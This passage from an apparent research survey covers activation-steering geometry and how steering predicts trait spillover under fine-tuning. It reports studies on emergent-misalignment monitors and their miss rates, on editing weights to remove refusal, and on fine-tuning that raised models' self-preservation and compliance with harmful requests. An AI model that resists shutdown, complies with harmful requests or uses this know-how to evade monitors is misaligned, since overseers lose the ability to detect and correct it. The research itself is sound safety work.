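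Lee and colleagues describe a reply from Park's group, which showed that the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is nearly orthogonal to the vector for "animal". This near-orthogonality disappears when a random vector $r$ replaces the vector for "animal". Lee and colleagues find the reply unconvincing because $r$ is nearly orthogonal to the mammal vector $m$, so $(m - r) \cdot r \approx -\lVert r \rVert^2$, which is nonzero whatever the model has learned.

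The result for real categories may also be automatic. Suppose the whitened word vectors are orthogonal with length one, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. With $N$ animals in the vocabulary, "mammal" · "animal" and "animal" · "animal" both equal $1/N$, so the test succeeds for any subset of any list of words.

The objection undermines orthogonality as evidence that the causal inner product has found the right geometry, but it does not show that the geometry is wrong. For predicting spillover, a value near zero means little, because two unrelated directions would also give one. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero values as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, an inference that the random categories call into question. The emotion words raise a further worry, because joy and sadness should affect each other strongly, and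 a measure that gives them a value near zero would miss this.

### Pulling a metric back through the layers

To use a geometry defined at a later layer, a researcher has to carry it back to the injection layer. A small push $a$ there becomes $Ja$ at the readout layer. If $g$ is the matrix that defines the inner product at the readout layer, the inner product of two pushes after they arrive is

$$(Ja)^\top g \,(Jb) = a^\top G\, b, \qquad G = J^\top g J.$$

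Replacing each dot product $a^\top b$ in the cosine with $a^\top G b$, where $G$ is the pullback metric, gives a downstream cosine. It measures the angle between the effects of the two vectors instead of the angle between the vectors.

Take $g = I$ and the first two-dimensional example, with $J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1.64 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{v_1^\top G v_2}{\sqrt{v_1^\top G v_1}\sqrt{v_2^\top G v_2}} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1.64}} \approx 0.625.$$

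The ordinary cosine between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is 0, so it misses a coupling that the downstream cosine detects. In the second example, where the ordinary cosine is 0.6 and neither vector affects the other trait, the downstream cosine is correctly 0.

Choosing $g = I$ gives every direction at the readout layer equal weight. A more principled choice measures how much the model's prediction changes, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a small change $\Delta\lambda$ in the final vector, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately $\tfrac12 \Delta\lambda^\top H \Delta\lambda$, where $H$, the Fisher information matrix, is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its current probability.

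If the model gave "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" equal probability, $H$ would equal the $\Sigma$ of the earlier example. The write directions for gender and language, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, have an ordinary cosine of −0.71 but would be orthogonal under this $H$. The causal inner product uses one covariance for every context, while $H$ changes with the prediction.

### FishBack

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses $G = J^\top H J$ to choose a steering vector. It represents the target concept by a read direction $\beta$ at the final layer and computes the concept's gradient at the injection layer, $q = J^\top \beta$. The vector that changes the concept by a given amount while changing the prediction least points along $G^{-1} q$, or a regularised version when $G$ has no inverse. Flat steering, which assumes $G = I$, moves along $q$.

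In the example with the 0.8 coupling and $g = I$, the gradient for trait 1 is $(1,0)$, and steering along it also raises trait 2 by 0.8. The corrected direction is $G^{-1}(1,0) = (1,-0.8)$, which becomes $(1,0)$ at the readout layer and doesn't change trait 2.

They also prove that if a vector changes the concept by the right amount but differs from the optimal one by $e$, it disturbs the output by an extra $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$. Two vectors with a low cosine can therefore disturb the output almost equally if they differ along directions that have little weight in $G$. There are many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the effective rank of $G$ was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, though that estimate covers only the 50 strongest directions.

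Wang and colleagues tested three concepts, which change "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran", on passages of web text where the model was about to choose between such forms. They steered with each method until the new form had 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. They then measured the KL divergence between the distributions over all other tokens before and after steering, and compared methods only where both had reached the same target.

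Flat steering along the recomputed gradient caused more off-target divergence than FishBack, by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen. The factors for an ordinary difference of means were 1.42, 2.22 and 1.77. These figures exclude the deepest layer tested on each of the larger models. The difference of means caused less divergence than FishBack in about 30% of cases. On Qwen, flat steering reached only 23 to 36% of its targets, so the factor of 2.45 comes from a minority of attempts.

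Kiho Park's group had already proposed steering with $H$ at the output layer. To test whether the pullback matters, Wang and colleagues applied $H$ unchanged at the injection layer. The table gives results for all ten layers. The "wins" column counts statistically significant advantages over flat steering and five existing methods, across the three verb forms. The next column is the off-target divergence under the unchanged $H$ divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favour the pullback.

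| Model | Layer | Significant wins for FishBack | Divergence with unchanged $H$, relative to FishBack | Cases compared with unchanged $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 10 of 16 | 1.35 | 108 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 14 of 16 | 1.62 | 121 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 16 of 18 | 2.72 | 109 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 18 of 18 | 2.60 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 of 17 | 0.98 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 10 of 18 | 1.16 | 5 |
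| Llama 3 8B | 24 | 1 of 18 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 | 1.41 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18 of 18 | 1.98 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2 of 18 | 3.56 | 13 |

The pullback was significantly better than the unchanged $H$ at every layer of GPT-2 Small and Qwen. The Llama results are inconclusive because the unchanged $H$ rarely reached all four targets there. On the two larger models, the unchanged $H$ hardly corrected the raw gradient, and the two directions had a cosine of about 0.95 at early and middle layers. The pullback's advantage over the unchanged $H$ was larger near the output, which is odd because fewer layers separate the two metrics there. Wang and colleagues report this but don't explain it.

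FishBack's advantage over the other steering methods almost vanished at layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, about three quarters of the way through each model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flatter metric, which leaves less to correct. They measure flatness by the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $G$ to the smallest, with a smaller ratio meaning a flatter metric. In Qwen, the ratio fell from 18,000 at layer 18 to 2,900 at layer 27, which fits their explanation. But in Llama, the ratio was about the same at layers 16 and 24 (4,000 and 3,900), while FishBack's significant wins fell from ten to one. In GPT-2 Small, FishBack's advantage did not shrink in the deepest layer.

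### Learned metrics and curved paths

Calculating $J$ for a large model takes a lot of compute. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network to map activations into a space where distances match the differences between the model's output distributions. The Jacobian of this network, $J_\varphi$, gives a substitute metric, $J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi + \epsilon I$. The network has far fewer outputs than inputs, so without the term $\epsilon I$ many directions would have zero length.

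In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, with similar tasks for months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which forms a loop for weekdays. They did the same for the output distributions. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.89 to 0.999 across the four tasks. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.36 to 0.89.

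Steering along the curve moved probability through neighbouring days in order, while steering along a straight line made it jump between days that are not adjacent. With Oozeer and colleagues' learned metric, the probability of the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as high as with the better baseline. The metric also kept the intermediate outputs closer to natural ones for weekdays and months, but it did worse than the baselines for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

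Both studies rely on a small, known set of answers, and someone steering for agreeableness has no equivalent set of tokens to fit a curve through or to train the network on. Still, the results show that straight-line geometry can give the wrong distance between two behaviours, even within one task.

### From total output change to one trait

$G$ is symmetric, so a downstream cosine is no better than the ordinary one for pairs like thoroughness and disclosure of uncertainty. In the example with the 0.8 coupling, the downstream cosine is 0.625, but steering trait 1 moves trait 2 by 0.8 and steering trait 2 doesn't move trait 1.

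The metric is also local, because $J$ and $H$ depend on the current activation. FishBack updates the metric as it steers, but a screening test would need one number for many prompts. If a coupling's sign differs between prompts, averaging $G$ can hide the coupling because the off-diagonal entries cancel, and averaging $J$ can hide it too.

The larger difficulty in predicting spillover between named traits is that $G$ counts every change in the output. Unlike the ordinary cosine, the downstream cosine correctly ignores a shared component that has no effect on the prediction. But if the shared component changes punctuation, the downstream cosine will be high even when neither vector affects the other's trait. FishBack's off-target divergence has the same limitation because it adds up changes over all tokens outside the target concept. An operator therefore cannot use it to determine whether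 steering for agreeableness has made the model more sycophantic.

A researcher could restrict the metric to one trait by setting $g = r_j r_j^\top$, where $r_j$ is trait $j$'s read direction. The pulled-back inner product of $v_i$ and $v_j$ is then

$$v_i^\top J^\top r_j\, r_j^\top J v_j = (r_j^\top J v_i)(r_j^\top J v_j),$$

the effect of vector $i$ on trait $j$ multiplied by the effect of vector $j$ on its own trait. Dividing by the square of the second factor gives the spillover as a fraction of the on-target effect. Each target trait now has its own metric, so the result need not be the same in both directions. It is also the first-order formula again, and it depends on a good estimate of $r_j$, which was the main source of error in Ong and colleagues' forecast.

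## Traits changed by fine-tuning

Every measure so far, from the raw cosine to the pulled-back metric, describes a model with fixed weights. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights. This alters both the activations and the downstream map, so a coupling measured by steering may change size or disappear in the fine-tuned model.

### A weight change compared with an added vector

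Suppose training changes the injection-layer activation on some prompt from $h$ to $h + \delta h$, and the downstream map from $F$ to $F + \delta F$. With the read direction $r_j$ held fixed, the change in trait $j$ is, to first order,

$$\Delta s_j \approx r_j^\top J\, \delta h + r_j^\top \delta F(h).$$

Steering toward trait $i$ gives $\alpha\, r_j^\top J v_i$. Fine-tuning gives the same result if $\delta h = \alpha v_i$ and $\delta F = 0$, but it usually violates both conditions. Training shifts the activation in whatever direction lowers the loss on the examples, which need not be $v_i$ and can vary between prompts. Steering has no equivalent of the term $\delta F(h)$. Training can also change $r_j$, because it can update the weights of the components that detect the trait.

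In the earlier two-number stream with $J = I$, $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1)$, steering agreeableness (trait 1) does not change sycophancy (trait 2). If we then fine-tune the model on agreeable replies, half of which also flatter the user, the later layers may learn to write 0.5 along $(0,1)$. Sycophancy then rises, although both the cosine and the steering experiment predicted no change. In a model that starts with the 0.8 coupling, fine-tuning on replies that are agreeable but never flattering can remove that coupling.

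Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out the comparison for a single gated MLP, $W_d(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h)$. With $a_g = W_g h$ and $a_u = W_u h$, adding a small $\Delta h$ to its input changes the output by

$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g \Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u \Delta h)\big].$$

For small changes to the weights, the expression has the same form, with $(\Delta W_g) h$ and $(\Delta W_u) h$ replacing $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$. It also gains a term $(\Delta W_d)\, m$, where $m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u$ is the output of the hidden units. This term lets training change what the hidden units add to the layer's output without changing which inputs activate them.

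Adila and colleagues are right that the extra term is the only difference in the form of the equations, but a fixed steering vector contributes the same $W_g \Delta h$ on every prompt, whereas $(\Delta W_g) h$ depends on the prompt, and training can set $\Delta W_g$ and $\Delta W_u$ separately. Their method learns an adjustment that varies with $h$ and acts after the whole layer. On average, it came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but models with similar task accuracy can still differ in their side effects.

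### Training that installs a vector

Steering results would carry over exactly to fine-tuning if training only added a constant vector $b = \alpha v$ to the residual stream, a case that *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes. Some fine-tuning comes close to this.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher model whose system prompt tells it to love something, such as owls. The teacher writes number sequences, and a student copy of the same model comes to prefer owls after being fine-tuned on them. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations along one direction, and training moves the student's activations along nearly the same direction. When the researchers reset the component of the student's activations along its learned direction to the original model's value, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

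Steering also predicted which preferences the student would learn. Across 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of steering with the teacher's vector at inference correlated with the preference the student acquired (0.752). Steering could not induce a preference for four animals, and those preferences did not transfer to the student.

This is the best evidence that a steering experiment can predict a change from fine-tuning, but it covers only a vector's effect on its own trait. The training data came from a model that differed from the student by roughly one vector, so the student had little else to learn. Replies from people or from a different model differ from the student's own in many ways at once. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank update to the weights. Under full fine-tuning, students learned the vector less consistently and did not pick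 up the preferences.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar partial match. When a constant vector extracted from a LoRA fine-tune was added to the original model at early layers, it performed as well as the fine-tune on the test task, but its results varied more and generalised less well.

### Directions before and after training

Trait directions extracted early in training can still steer the finished model, even though the directions move during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they still changed those traits in the finished chat model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) extracted the refusal direction repeatedly during instruction tuning and found that it drifted away from the original in all three models, most sharply in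 the early stages. These results are compatible because many different vectors can have the same effect on one trait.

Neither study measured off-target effects, which depend on the downstream map. *Steering Awareness* provides more direct evidence that fine-tuning can change this map. It fitted one map from injected vectors to later activations in the original model, and another after training the model to report when someone steers it. Injecting the shift predicted by the trained model's map made the trained model report steering, but injecting the shift predicted by the original model's map did not. The training targeted this response, so ordinary fine-tuning may change the map less.

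Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning is a poor way to find out which traits changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations had a cosine above 0.96 with their original values, while the sparse autoencoder features computed from them changed substantially, especially in deeper layers. This high cosine may mostly reflect a large average component that activations share across nearly all text.

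### Predicting a trained trait from its own vector

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether persona vectors track how fine-tuning changes a model's character. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that openly showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and on data with narrower faults, such as wrong solutions to math problems. Models trained on some of the narrow datasets developed all three traits. The researchers measured how far training had moved each model's average activation along each persona vector.

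Chen and colleagues found that the shift along a trait's vector during fine-tuning correlated with that trait's score afterward at 0.76 to 0.97. Correlations between the shift along one trait's vector and the score on another trait were lower, at 0.34 to 0.86. They take the gap as evidence that each vector carries information specific to its trait, which seems right. But a cross-trait correlation of 0.86 also means that some traits rose and fell together across datasets. The vectors may overlap, or training on one dataset may produce several faults at once, and these correlations can't distinguish the two explanations.

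A shift measured after training can be used to monitor a model, but not to forecast what training will do. For forecasting, Anthropic used the projection difference, which measures the gap along a persona vector between the training replies and the model's own replies to the same prompts. Anthropic reports that it predicted which datasets would induce which traits. In a large collection of real conversations, training on the samples with the highest projection difference also produced more of the trait than training on random samples did.

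The cosine test is a special case of this forecast. If the training replies differed from the model's own only by showing trait $i$, the gap would be proportional to $v_i$, and its projection on $v_j$ would be proportional to $\cos(v_i, v_j)$. Real datasets differ in other ways too, which affect the projection difference but not the cosine. The projection difference is therefore probably the better screen for an operator who already has the training data. It still assumes that training on data with a gap along $v_j$ will change trait $j$.

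In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether trait directions can detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow fault such as insecure code. They checked 468 checkpoints from the training of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A monitor that used only an evil persona vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. A monitor that used seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, missed 1.8% and flagged 2.0%. Seven random directions missed 43.9%. The seven-direction monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it fired at the same checkpoint where misbehaviour crossed the threshold.

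The researchers also found that a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in how training moved the models through the seven trait coordinates, mainly toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. On Llama and Gemma, harmless mathematics training moved the model in almost the same direction as harmful medical advice, but less far. The axis still accounted for 67 to 98% of the variance after the researchers corrected for the cosines between the trait vectors, so overlap between the vectors does not explain it. Training can therefore move several traits together for reasons that have little to do with the angles between their vectors.

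Geometry is better at predicting which prompts will show a trained change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the further a prompt's activation in the untrained model was from that of the average training prompt, measured by cosine, the less misaligned the trained model's reply tended to be. This held in all twelve settings, but it concerns prompts rather than pairs of traits.

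### Spillover among 24 trained traits

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* measures trained spillover directly. The study covers 24 traits, among them agreeableness, sycophancy, power-seeking and willingness to claim sentience, in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before chat training) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers induced each trait in up to four ways:

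- a system prompt that asks for the trait;
- eight example replies in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example replies;
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward.

A judge scored every fine-tuned model on all 24 traits. The researchers had removed test questions that drew out more than one trait, and dropped 24 of the 240 runs because the intended trait hardly changed. Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the intended change.

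The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, over all pairs of different traits.

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift: the average effect on trait B of training all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Training on data meant to teach no trait in particular | 0.34 |
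| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, under various instructions | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| The model's own forecast | about 0.24 |
| Symmetry: the effect of B on A as a guide to the effect of A on B | 0.18 |

No predictor used a measured angle. Under one set of instructions, Claude was to assume that traits are directions and that spillover follows their alignment, but it had only the trait definitions, questions and rubrics, so it had to guess how the directions aligned. None of the theories Claude received clearly improved its predictions over having no theory.

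An appendix reports angles for an earlier set of traits, using the base version of Qwen3-8B. For each of 24 fine-tuned models, the researchers measured the average shift in activations at layer 31. The cosines between all 276 pairs of shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because of a shared component that made up about half of each shift's length. After the researchers removed this component, the shifts for traits that behave as opposites pointed in opposite directions no more than those for random pairs did. They compared the cosines with clusters of traits, not with spillover, so it remains untested whether cosines predict spillover from fine-tuning.

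The drift predictor doesn't use information about which trait the researchers trained, yet it predicts spillover as well as system prompts do. On Qwen3.5-9B, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model, so fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo some of the chat training. After fine-tuning, the model claimed sentience more readily, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user.

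Drift may also explain why supervised fine-tuning is highly asymmetric. If training A changes B by $d_B + c_{AB}$, where $d_B$ is B's drift, then training B changes A by $d_A + c_{BA}$. These effects can differ a lot even if $c_{AB} = c_{BA}$. Under GRPO, the effect in the reverse direction predicted spillover at 0.56, and only the other models' results predicted it better, at 0.63. The study doesn't test whether removing drift would make supervised fine-tuning equally symmetric.

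Low symmetry alone does not rule out the cosine as a predictor of spillover. If the effect of trait A on trait B and the effect of B on A correlate at $\rho$ across pairs, the best symmetric predictor explains a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance, roughly 59% for supervised fine-tuning and 78% for GRPO. The same limit is milder for steering, since most mutual pairs in Ong and colleagues' matrices had matching signs.

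Some of the spillover would be hard to predict from the traits' names. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. The researchers acknowledge that the example replies carry more than the intended trait, which may have caused part of this spillover. All three models were also trained on the same replies, which could inflate the 0.71. Each run used one random seed.

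### Adding a trait vector during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector while the model trains on data that would teach the trait, then removes it after training. Because the vector already supplies the shift, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering at a dose of 1.25 returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%, compared with 93% without steering. Subtracting the vector after training, at a dose that also returned hallucination to its original level, cut accuracy to 37%. They also measured general knowledge, but not refusal.

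In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured refusal in three models fine-tuned on sycophancy or hallucination data with the matching vector at doses from 0 to 3. The arrows show the change from a dose of 0, which is plain fine-tuning, to a dose of 3. HarmBench and XSTest measure compliance with unsafe requests, so a lower figure is safer.

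| Model | Hallucination vector: HarmBench | Hallucination score at dose 3 | Sycophancy vector: HarmBench | Sycophancy vector: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. General knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any sweep, so a capability test would not have revealed the change. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and on every model at least two safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions.

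Much of the apparent gain in safety may come from the vector preventing harm that fine-tuning would otherwise have caused. Plain fine-tuning on the hallucination data left the models far more compliant with harmful requests than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data did, and the vector may have kept the models from learning that compliance. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety benchmarks on the original models or on models steered at inference, so we can't tell from their audit whether the same vector affects refusal in the same way without training. They also added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at all layers, which may be why so much hallucination remained.

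Each data point comes from a single run and has no confidence interval. The fall of 39 to 85 points under the hallucination vector is probably too large and consistent to be noise, but a rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could easily be noise.

### From a steering result to a weight edit

An operator can also build a steering direction into the weights permanently, for example by editing them so that they no longer write along the refusal direction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) followed such edits through further training. In one condition, supervised fine-tuning restored 69% of the refusal behaviour that the edit had removed but reversed only about 1% of the edit. Refusal had evidently returned by another route, so an operator who checked only whether training had reversed the edit would have missed its return. Across all conditions, training changed the weights along the edited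 direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but that change was nearly at right angles to the one that would have undone the edit.

A steering experiment supports a claim about a weight edit only to the extent that the edit acts like a constant added vector. A learned bias acts this way, and LoRA training on the outputs of a steered copy of the same model roughly does too. In these cases, the coupling measured by steering is a reasonable first estimate of the coupling after training. With ordinary training data, steering can still suggest which traits to test. But training may change a trait that steering left alone, through drift or because the examples teach it, and a coupling found by steering may vanish if the examples contradict it.

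None of these studies measured spillover from both steering and fine-tuning in the same model. Someone could extract vectors for the 24 traits in Qwen3.5-9B, steer with each, and correlate the resulting spillover matrix with the one from fine-tuning. To be useful, the steering matrix would need a correlation above 0.58, which drift gives without any information about the trait being trained.
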